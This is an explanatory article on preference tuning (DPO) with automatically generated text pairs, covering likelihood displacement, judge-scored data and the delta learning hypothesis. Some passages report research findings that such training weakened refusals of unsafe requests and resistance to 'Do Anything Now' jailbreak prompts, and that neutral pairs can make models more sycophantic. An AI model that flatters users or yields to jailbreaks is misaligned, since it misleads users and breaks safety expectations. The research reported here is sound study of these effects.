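# Preference tuning on automatically generated text pairs, and whether learned quality judgement transfers to other tasks

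## How a model learns from pairs of better and worse text

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training in which a developer takes two responses to the same prompt, marks one as better, and adjusts the model to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. The marks originally came from human annotators, who are slow and expensive. Today other models or simple programs provide much of the feedback and many of the texts. A script can damage a good paragraph to make a bad one, or a second model can score several answers and keep the best and the worst.

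Pairs made this way cost little, and developers can produce them by the hundred thousand, but it is less clear what a model learns from them. A model that can tell intact paragraphs from damaged ones may have learned only the signs of that particular damage. Or it may have become better at judging quality in general, and that ability might carry over into its own writing or problem solving. Evidence that training improved a model's judgement does not show that its other abilities improved as a result.

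### Probabilities, imitation and contrast

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a response has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its probability is 0.01. Real responses often run to hundreds of tokens and their probabilities are tiny, so researchers use natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The logarithm of 0.01 is about −4.6. A log-probability of −20 means roughly two chances in a billion, and a response at −19 is about 2.7 times as likely as one at −20.

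Most of what a model can do comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example responses. Training lowers a number called the loss, which in SFT is the negative log-probability of the example response, so that response becomes more likely. SFT teaches a model to answer a question instead of continuing the text, but the examples don't show what a worse answer would look like.

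A preference pair adds that information by providing two responses to one prompt, a chosen (better) response and a rejected (worse) one. In *Lecture 1* of a course on training models after pretraining, Lambert gives a pair for a prompt that asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The chosen response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. The rejected response attributes the colour to light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". SFT on the chosen response would reinforce everything in it, including the many features it shares with the rejected one, such as fluency and relevance, while a method that learns from the pair can concentrate on the difference.

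### From preferences to the DPO loss

Until 2023, developers usually used pairs to train a language model in two stages. They trained a reward model, a separate model that scores responses, and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model toward high-scoring responses. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither the separate model nor reinforcement learning. DPO is much simpler to run and, according to Lambert, dominated the training of open models in 2024.

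The derivation starts from an assumption about how comparisons come out. In the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a one-point lead gives 0.73.

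Next comes a goal for training. The model should earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for leaving the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference tuning. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ (beta) times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Without the penalty, the model could drift into text on which the reward is unreliable. This goal has an exact solution. The best possible model, $\pi^*$, takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

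$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is far too many to compute. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Since $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, it cancels in the subtraction. What remains is a formula for the probability of a preference that contains nothing but the probabilities of two language models. Training makes the observed preferences as probable as possible, which means reducing this loss, averaged over all pairs:

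$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ is the rejected one. The model being trained has adjustable parameters $\theta$ and assigns a response $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The reference model assigns the same response the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The logarithm is natural, and $\sigma$ and $\beta$ are as above.

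Each of the two terms inside the brackets is the implicit reward of a text, which is beta times the logarithm of the ratio between the tuned model's probability for that text and the frozen reference model's. It is positive if training has made the text more likely and negative if less likely. The two models can therefore score any text without a separate reward model. Because $Z(x)$ has dropped out, these scores can only be used to compare responses to the same prompt.

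A small example shows the loss at work. Let beta be 0.1, and let the reference model give the chosen response a log-probability of −20 and the rejected response −22. Training starts from the reference model, so at that point both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0)$, or 0.693. After some training the chosen response stands at −19 and the rejected response at −25. One has gained 1 and the other has lost 3, a difference of 4. Multiplying by beta gives 0.4, $\sigma(0.4)$ is 0.599, and the loss is 0.513. Suppose instead that training had ended at −23 and −29:

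| | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Implicit reward, chosen | Implicit reward, rejected | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −20 | −22 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −19 | −25 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.513 |
| Both fall | −23 | −29 | −0.3 | −0.7 | 0.513 |

The loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so it is the same in the last two rows, even though the chosen response in the last row has become about twenty times less likely than it was at the start.

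Beta controls how far the model moves from its reference during training. With beta at 0.5, the same difference of 4 would bring the loss down to 0.127, and moving further could reduce it only slightly. With beta at 0.01, the loss would still be 0.673. A larger beta therefore keeps the model closer to its reference.

Each training step weights a pair by $\sigma$ of the rejected response's implicit reward minus the chosen one's, so pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order have more influence. In the example, this weight starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.40. Over a whole run, the weight becomes concentrated on the difficult pairs. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 1,000 pairs and added up the weights. The top tenth of pairs held 12% of the total after one epoch (one pass through the data)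 and 52% after three. This is a reason for care with automatic marks, since a wrongly marked pair is likely to be among the difficult ones.

Related methods train on the same pairs but change the loss. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from the same course, describes Identity Preference Optimization, which sets a target of $1/(2\beta)$ for the difference between the two log-ratios and penalises differences above or below it. With beta at 0.1 the target is 5, so the difference of 4 in the example is nearly enough. DPO has no such target, and its loss keeps shrinking, ever more slowly, as the difference grows. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also covers SLiC-HF, whose ranking term drops to zero once the chosen response leads by a set margin. SLiC-HF adds an SFT term to keep the probability of a good response from falling, which addresses the problem in the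 last row of the table.

### When both texts become less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for training runs like the one in that last row, in which the loss falls as intended but the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls too. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so when both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses gain it. The paper calls displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

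Sasaki and Sato measured displacement in GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, on 100 pairs of human preferences. Between the first epoch and the thousandth, the average log-probability fell from −247.2 to −308.3 for the chosen responses and from −258.9 to −436.9 for the rejected ones. The gap between the two, which DPO optimises, widened from 11.7 to 128.6, so the run succeeded by that measure.

Displacement also appears in runs of ordinary length, not only in extreme settings such as a thousand passes over 100 pairs. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs on pairs of summaries. Of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. Quality also fell, with GPT-4 preferring the tuned model's new summaries to the starting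 model's in 51.8% of cases after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Their beta was only 0.01, which lets the model move far from its starting point, so other settings may produce a smaller decline. *DPO-Shift* (2025) describes the same fall in probability on test data, so the effect is not limited to training examples.

Pipano and colleagues give a mathematical explanation for why the penalty for leaving the reference model fails to prevent this. The derivation of DPO begins with a penalty that covers every possible response, but a penalty that covers only the responses in the training data leads to exactly the same loss. Under that narrower penalty, the ideal solution gives every training response, including the chosen ones, at most 37% (one divided by $e$) of its reference probability. The result requires some response outside the data to have a reward at least as high as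 those inside it, which is a mild condition because the data contain only two responses per prompt and leave out countless others. However, the result applies to ideal solutions, and we can infer little from it about the path that training takes.

Razin and colleagues studied how token probabilities change during training in a minimal case, with one prompt and single-token responses. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B to favour "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. In Llama-3-8B, training on "Sure" over "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised those of "No" and "Never". They attribute this to how the model scores tokens. It holds a vector for each token, and a token's score depends on how well that vector lines up with the model's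 internal state. Training on a pair moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the other's. If the tokens are close in meaning, the subtraction removes most of what they share, and the remainder can point toward tokens with unrelated or opposite meanings.

Displacement can also happen with full sentences. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs that should have strengthened its refusals of unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a standard test dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Pairs whose two responses produced similar internal states in the model did the most damage. Other researchers have attributed displacement to limited model capacity, the preceding SFT stage or many training examples. The single-token experiments show that it can occur without the complications of a large data set, though these may still make it worse.

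Similarity matters a good deal for automatic pairs, because a damaged text is usually a close copy of the original. Such pairs are not necessarily dangerous, however. Razin and colleagues found that overlap in wording was a poor guide to which pairs caused displacement, and that only a measure based on the model's internal states identified them well. Tasks with few right answers are probably the most exposed, because probability that leaves a correct solution can easily move to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier studies in which DPO tended to lower performance in mathematics and reasoning. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that in Pythia-410M, a small research model, part of the lost probability moved to outputs that the model already favoured.

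Displacement also shows why models that judge text equally well can differ in how well they write. The two trained models in the table above have the same gap between implicit rewards, 0.4, so they judge that pair identically. But one has become more likely to produce the good response, while the other has become much less likely to produce it.

### Making pairs without annotators

Developers have several ways to obtain pairs without asking anyone to compare texts:

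- Damage a good text, for instance by shuffling its words, and use the original as the chosen response.
- Give the same prompt to a stronger and a weaker model, and treat the stronger model's answer as the better one.
- Sample several answers from one model and let a judge score them. A judge is a language model with instructions to grade a text or to pick the better of two.
- Change the prompt. The developer asks for a good answer, then asks again with instructions that should produce a worse one, and presents both as answers to the original prompt.
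- Use traces that people leave for other reasons, such as citations of research papers.

The methods differ in how reliably they label the better text. When one text is a damaged version of the other, there is little doubt about which is worse, but the damage may not resemble anything a person or a model would write. The stronger of two models gives the better answer on average, but not every time. Changing the prompt gives a correct label only if the model did worse under the second set of instructions. A judge's scores reflect the judge's own tastes, and citations reflect fame and fashion as well as merit. With any of these methods, the two texts may also differ in ways unrelated to quality, such as length, and a model can learn that difference instead.

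Developers routinely use judge scoring. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Japanese project applied it to two open models that had already been through SFT, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. For each prompt, the developers sampled four answers from the model they were about to train, so each model learned from its own answers. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b then scored each answer from 1 to 10 for qualities such as usefulness, correctness and depth. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected response, if the highest score was above 6 and at least 2 points above the lowest.

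Under this rule, four answers with scores of 8, 7, 7 and 5 yield a pair. Scores of 9, 9, 8 and 8 do not, because the gap between best and worst is too small. Scores of 6, 3, 2 and 2 are also rejected, because even the best answer is mediocre. The rule keeps prompts on which the model sometimes does well and sometimes does badly. For safety prompts, the judge scored answers from 1 to 5, and a pair required a best score above 3 and a gap of at least 1.

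To limit irrelevant differences, Liu and colleagues also dropped pairs in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, and they told the judge not to mark down short reasoning. That left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger, on which they ran DPO for two epochs with beta at 0.5. The model that acted as judge had also written most of the answers for the SFT stage, so its preferences influenced both stages of training, which limits what can be concluded from the scores.

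### Text pairs and verdict pairs

In LLM-jp-4, both members of a pair are answers to a user's prompt. This report calls two different answers or passages a text pair, and training on text pairs changes what the model writes. A verdict pair consists of two judgements of the same text, one right and one wrong, and training on verdict pairs changes how the model judges.

The two answers about the sky can be used to make either a text pair or a verdict pair. In the text pair, the prompt is the question and the chosen response is the sentence about Rayleigh scattering. To make a verdict pair, a developer puts the question and both answers into the prompt and asks which answer is better. The chosen response says that the first answer is better because it names the mechanism, and the rejected response says that the second is better. DPO works the same way on both kinds of pair.

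A model can become a better judge by ranking texts more accurately with its implicit reward or by stating more accurate verdicts. Training on text pairs directly shapes the implicit reward, which can be tested on new pairs. Ranking those pairs correctly does not establish that the model will state the right verdict when asked to compare two texts. Training on verdict pairs directly trains that second ability, but it does not directly train the model to write better answers.

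### Four degrees of transfer

Transfer is improvement, caused by training, on a task or data that the training did not contain, and it comes in degrees. For example, a model might learn from verdict pairs about news summaries, where a script made the worse summary by altering names and numbers.

| What improves | In the example | Controls needed |
|---|---|---|
| New examples of the same judgement | Spotting altered names in summaries of unseen articles | The untrained model; random labels |
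| New kinds of judgement | Recognising a badly organised summary or a weak argument | The untrained model; reversed labels |
| Better writing or solving | Writing more accurate summaries | Reversed or random labels; equal training on good texts alone |
| Unrelated tasks | Solving mathematics problems | The untrained model; equal training on something else |

Measuring the effect of preference tuning requires, at minimum, comparing the tuned model with the same model before tuning. Many published recipes omit this comparison. Liu and colleagues compare the finished LLM-jp-4 models with an earlier generation and with other developers' models, but not with the same models just before DPO, so their results cannot show what the pairs contributed.

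A stricter control uses random labels. The developer repeats the training on the same texts but randomly chooses which text in each pair to label as better. The training still covers the same subject matter and the required form of verdict, but the labels carry no information about quality. If this model improves as much as one trained on the true labels, learned judgement did not cause the improvement. Tests of the same judgement on new examples must also use texts from sources not used in training, since a good score may otherwise reflect memorisation.

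Reversed labels are a sharper test because they train the model just as strongly to prefer the worse text. They are especially useful when testing the model on new kinds of judgement. A model used as a judge often has biases, such as picking whichever answer comes first, and almost any training on comparisons may correct some of them, which would raise its scores on every kind of comparison. If training on reversed labels produces the same gain, the gain came from correcting these biases, not from learning to recognise quality.

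If a model writes or solves problems better after preference tuning, the main alternative to learned judgement as an explanation is exposure to good text. A model trained on thousands of accurate summaries might write more accurate ones without having learned to judge anything. To separate the two explanations, the model can be compared with one trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the good texts alone for the same number of steps. For unrelated tasks, the comparison should be with a model given an equal amount of training on other material, since further training of any kind can raise or lower scores.

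There is some reason to expect little transfer to tasks as distant as mathematics. Sasaki and Sato measured which parameters of GPT-2 Medium respond most strongly to pairs about helpfulness and to pairs about harmlessness. The top 1% of parameters for the two tasks overlapped by 11% under DPO, against 49% under SFT. They attribute the smaller overlap to tokens that the chosen and rejected responses share, whose contributions to the update largely cancel, leaving an update specific to the difference between the responses. An update this narrow should do little to help or harm other abilities. But both tasks were preference tasks, the model was small, and they measured only the start of training, so the result doesn't show how preference tuning affects mathematics scores in a much larger model.

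## Pairs made from a small model and a smaller one

One of the cheapest ways to make preference pairs needs only two models from the same family, such as the 3-billion- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, a series of open models from Alibaba. Both models answer the same prompts, and the developer always marks the larger model's answer as chosen, without checking it. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used pairs like these to train a model that was already about as capable as the larger of the two. The pairs raised its scores as much as pairs that had cost thousands of dollars to label.

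This is surprising because imitating such answers would normally make the model worse, or at best leave it where it was.

### The hypothesis

Geng and colleagues propose that some naturally occurring pairs meet two conditions:

1. The chosen response is no better than what the model can already write, so SFT on it does harm or at best does not help.
2. Preference tuning on the pair nevertheless improves the model beyond the quality of the chosen response.

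The idea is that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if it already writes better answers than both. For example, if one mediocre answer is better than another because it checks its arithmetic, a stronger model can learn to check its own arithmetic more often. The paper calls the quality gap between the two answers the "delta".

If SFT on the chosen responses lowers a model's scores, exposure to good text cannot explain why DPO on the pairs raises them. The hypothesis concerns only some pairs, so one failed pair does not refute it. The practical question is how often such pairs work.

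### Controlled experiments

In the simplest experiment, Geng and colleagues replaced quality with the number of bold headings in an answer, which a program can count. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write answers with exact numbers of headings, then trained the same model on 16,384 examples. Before training, the model averaged 5.9 headings per answer.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
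|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 preferred over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred over a different answer with 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three headings lowered its heading count, while training it to prefer three headings over two raised the count almost fourteenfold. The results for reversed and equal pairs rule out the possibility that DPO raises the count whatever the labels are. But an answer with 81 headings is not good by any normal standard, and in one published example the tuned model put nearly every word in bold. The model could learn from the pairs that more headings were better, but not how many were too many.

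Two further experiments measured average performance on eight standard benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, coding, truthfulness and instruction following. One started from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers by many models, scored by GPT-4. The researchers removed every answer by a model that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, and trained two Llama models on the rest. The remaining answers were weak, but a strong judge, GPT-4, had still picked the better one in each pair.

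The other experiment used no judge. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 3B Llama model answered the same 50,000 prompts, and preference tuning then trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers to the 3B model's. Because every chosen response came from the 8B model, none was better than what it already wrote.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average of 8 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on the chosen weak UltraFeedback answers | 56.1 |
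| DPO on the weak UltraFeedback pairs | 64.5 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, its own answers over the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the 3B model's answers over its own | 63.2 |

SFT on the weak UltraFeedback answers lowered the average by nearly eight points, while DPO on pairs containing the same answers raised it by 0.6. The 3B model showed the same pattern, falling from 57.8 to 54.0 with SFT and rising to 59.0 with DPO. The gains are small, and a difference of 0.4 points would mean little alone. They are more convincing because DPO on the same pairs with the labels swapped lowered the average by 0.7.

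### The Tülu 3 recipe without its judge

For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues used Tülu 3, a set of openly documented models and training recipes from the Allen Institute for AI. Its preference stage starts with about 271,000 prompts and Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a Llama model already trained with SFT. Strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, answer the prompts, and GPT-4o scores the answers. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt becomes the chosen response, and a lower-scoring one the rejected response. The scoring alone costs about $10,000.

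The researchers kept the starting model and the prompts but replaced everything else. A small model wrote all the chosen responses, and the next smaller model in its family wrote the rejected ones. After they removed duplicate prompts, 264,806 pairs remained. Writing the responses with a 3B model took about 6% of the computation the original recipe needed.

In one pair, the prompt is a word problem about how many of 30 cupcakes are left after everyone in a class gets one. The class has 27 pupils, three of them absent, plus a teacher and an aide. Qwen 2.5 3B gave the right answer, 4. The 1.5B model left out the two adults and answered 6. In other pairs, the larger model's response had more detail, or included reasoning where the smaller model's response had only an answer.

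| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tülu-3-8B-SFT after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, scored by GPT-4o | Several models | 63.0 |

These scores are averages over 11 benchmarks. The best small pair did as well as the original data, even though GPT-4o rated its chosen responses lower, at 3.98 out of 5 against 4.44. The difference of 0.4 between their benchmark averages is too small to rank the two, particularly because the researchers kept the best of five random seeds, a practice they took from the Tülu developers.

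The best pair is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than the Llama pair. Qwen 2.5 3B was slightly ahead of the student on average and scored twice as high on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems (63.1 against 31.2), so part of the gain could have come from seeing better mathematics. On GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7 and the student 76.0, yet training on the Llama pair raised the student's score to 81.5. Even chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which was 11.4 points behind the student on average, brought a gain of 2.1.

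The improvement was also uneven. With the best pair, over a third of the total gain came from AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The score there rose from 12.2 to 36.1. The other ten benchmarks rose by a little over 4 points on average, with a gain of 11.4 points on MATH and a small loss on one of the two coding tests. Since the training prompts included mathematics and coding, these scores are evidence of better answers to familiar kinds of question, but they provide little evidence about unrelated tasks.

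Labelling pairs by model size worked about as well as labelling them with GPT-4o. When GPT-4o relabelled the best pairs, it agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of them, and training on its labels gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from size alone. The recipe also worked on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, another Allen Institute model, which rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the Qwen pairs and to 54.8 with the judged data its developers had made for it. Replacing DPO with SimPO, a related method that needs no reference model, gave Tülu an average of 62.4.

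Preferring the larger model's answers can hurt the student on tasks where the larger model is worse. On a test of resistance to "Do Anything Now" prompts, which try to talk a model out of its safety rules, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 49.0 and the 1.5B model scored 77.7 (higher is better). The size rule still treated the 3B model's answers as better, and the student's score fell from 87.7 to 62.3. Its average over six safety tests fell from 93.2 to 85.5, though training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 87.3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) raises the related concern that pairs on neutral subjects can make a model more likely to agree with its users. Its experiments include training Tülu-3-8B-SFT on pairs from a large and a small Qwen model.

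### How large a gap, and how good an answer

The seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, form 21 pairs of a larger and a smaller model. Geng and colleagues built a data set from each pair on the same 100,000 prompts and had GPT-4o rate a sample of 10,000 responses per model from 1 to 5. Benchmark scores after DPO rose with the average rating gap between the paired models until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve. This helps explain why the small-model data could match it, since both had gaps beyond the point where a larger gap stops helping.

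There were exceptions. Training on pairs whose chosen responses came from the 1.5B model gave worse results than their gap would predict, probably because that model was so much weaker than the student. Training on pairs that favored 72B responses over 32B or 14B responses left the student worse than before. In those two runs, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell, which is the likelihood displacement described in the previous section. The researchers suspect that this is most harmful when both responses are much better than the student's own, because training then lowers the probability of good answers.

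They also grouped the 21 data sets by the model that wrote the chosen responses and took the best result in each group. Once that model was about as good as the student, using a stronger one added little. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than the student, and it helped more the stronger that model was. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model still gained more than SFT on responses from the 72B model. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already been through SFT on human and GPT-4o responses, so further imitation may have had less to add.

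### Why two poor teachers can improve a better student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model that sorts inputs into two classes. The input and the model are both lists of numbers. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds the products, and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. One such model, called the truth, is always right. How often any other model is right depends only on its alignment with the truth, which is the cosine of the angle between the two models' lists. An alignment of 1 means the model is always right, and 0 means it does no better than guessing.

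Two teachers label the inputs, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's label over the worse one's. Averaged over all inputs, training moves the student $\theta_0$ along the difference between the chosen teacher $\theta_c$ and the rejected teacher $\theta_r$, both scaled to length 1:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\,(\theta_c - \theta_r)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the total distance of training. In an example with four entries, the truth is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the student is (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0). The student's alignment is 0.8, so it is right about 80% of the time, and the 0.6 is its error. The better teacher is (0.5, 0, 0.866, 0) and the worse one is (0.3, 0, 0, 0.954). They are right about 67% and 60% of the time, well below the student. Their difference is (0.2, 0, 0.866, −0.954).

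| Step $\lambda$ | Student after the step | Length | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.80, 0.6, 0, 0) | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| 0.05 | (0.81, 0.6, 0.043, −0.048) | 1.010 | 0.802 |
| 0.2 | (0.84, 0.6, 0.173, −0.191) | 1.064 | 0.790 |

The alignment is the first entry divided by the length. A longer step keeps raising the first entry but also adds more of the teachers' errors through the third and fourth entries, which lengthen the list faster. The best step here is about 0.054, and any step beyond about 0.11 leaves the student worse than at the start.

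The theorem gives a condition for the first small step to help. Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the alignments of the student and the two teachers, and $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ for their errors, meaning everything in each list except its component along the truth. Training can help if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle > 0$$

where the angle brackets stand for multiplying entry by entry and adding up. The left-hand term is the useful signal from the gap. The right-hand term measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors reinforces the student's own. In the example the errors occupy different entries, so the right-hand term is zero and the result is 0.2 × 0.36, or 0.072. With thousands of entries, errors that point in random directions barely overlap. For a student that is right 80% of the time and teachers that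 are right 70% and 60% of the time, at least nine in ten random teacher pairs meet the condition once the lists have more than 2,000 entries.

The example shows that the student gains from the gap, but not that imitation does harm. A step of 0.05 towards the better teacher alone would raise the student's alignment to 0.808, more than the contrast achieves. The contrast has an advantage when the teachers share the student's error. Suppose the teachers are (0.5, 0.866, 0, 0) and (0.3, 0.954, 0, 0). A step of 0.05 towards the better one now lowers the student's alignment to 0.789, while the same step along their difference raises it to 0.806, because most of the shared error cancels. Models from one family probably share many errors because they learned from much the same text, and this may be part of why such pairs work.

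The theorem leaves out much of what happens in a language model. It covers yes-or-no labels on random inputs, and its loss has neither DPO's reference model nor its $\sigma$ function. It guarantees a gain only for a suitable amount of training, which nobody can calculate in advance for a real model. Its weakest assumption is that errors are random, since a student and its teachers may all have learned the same misconceptions from the web. It also implies that a larger gap always gives a larger gain, but in the experiments gains levelled off. Finally, it covers improvement only on the task that the teachers labelled, not transfer to a different one.

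### Quality gap or chosen quality

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, published a month later, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They also trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but found that the quality of the chosen response matters most and the rejected response matters little.

A reward model ranked five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from best to worst. When the worst response was always the rejected one, improving the chosen response from "low" to "best" raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the best response was always the chosen one, replacing a "high" rejected response with the worst one raised the score only from 33.6 to 36.5.

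Improving the chosen response also widens the gap between its reward score and that of the rejected response, so the researchers built further data sets to separate the two effects. When the gap stayed at about 3.5 points on the reward model's scale, better chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 8.7 points. When the chosen responses stayed the same, widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 in another set raised it by 0.8.

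Pan and colleagues also derive a formula for the model that DPO would ideally produce. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions from which the chosen and rejected responses come, then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

They point out that when beta is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model itself, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$. The tuned model then reproduces the chosen responses, and they think it unreasonable to expect much better. But with other rejected responses, the model can surpass the chosen ones under the same formula.

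Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the student is right half the time. The source of the chosen responses is right 30% of the time, the source of the rejected responses 20%, and beta is 1. The right answer gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.3/0.2, or 0.75, and the wrong answer gets 0.5 × 0.7/0.8, or 0.4375. After the weights are rescaled to sum to one, the student is right 63% of the time, about twice as often as the better source. If the rejected responses came from the student itself, it would be right 30% of the time. So the ceiling depends on where the rejected responses come from, and the formula is compatible with the delta learning hypothesis.

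The two studies' experimental results are also mostly compatible. Even training on pairs with a "low" UltraFeedback response chosen over a "worst" one raised AlpacaEval 2 from 12.7 to 25.8 and GSM8K from 76.8 to 79.3. On a smaller set of prompts from Open Assistant, a collection of volunteers' conversations, such pairs lowered the instruction-following score from 74.3 to 66.5. Both studies also found that once the gap between the paired responses is clear, widening it helps little.

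The main difference is the quality of the available responses. The delta learning hypothesis is about responses that are not worth imitating, but the best responses in Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback data were good enough that SFT on them, without any rejected responses, raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 35.8.

Geng and colleagues found little benefit from chosen responses better than the student's own, but Pan and colleagues found a large one. Their different measures may explain some of this disagreement. Pan and colleagues' 8.7-point gain was on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge grades style as well as substance. In the same comparison, mathematics improved by 0.7 points, and knowledge and instruction following by about 3 each. Geng and colleagues averaged scores across 11 benchmarks, most of which have fixed answers. They also varied which model wrote the chosen responses, whereas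 Pan and colleagues picked individual responses by their scores. A developer who has excellent responses has good reason to use them, and the case for weak pairs is strongest when such responses are unavailable or too expensive.

### What Olmo 3 did

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a later family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a version of the method in a full training recipe. Its "Think" models write out long reasoning before they answer. Such reasoning was available from few open models at the time, so it was impractical to use the usual approach of collecting answers from many models and having a judge score them. Instead, the developers used answers from Qwen3 32B as the preferred ones and answers from Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected ones, on 200,000 prompts.

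One of the two models in the pair, Qwen3 32B, was stronger than the 7B student being trained. It averaged 83.2 on the developers' benchmarks, and the student averaged 70.3. SFT on the 32B model's responses lowered the student's average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. A model with higher scores does not always write better training examples, and the developers suspect that the student's earlier SFT data was better than the 32B model's responses. The result supports the claim that training on the contrast between two responses can help a student even when imitating the stronger model's responses hurts it. It does not support the stronger claim that both responses can come from models weaker than the student.

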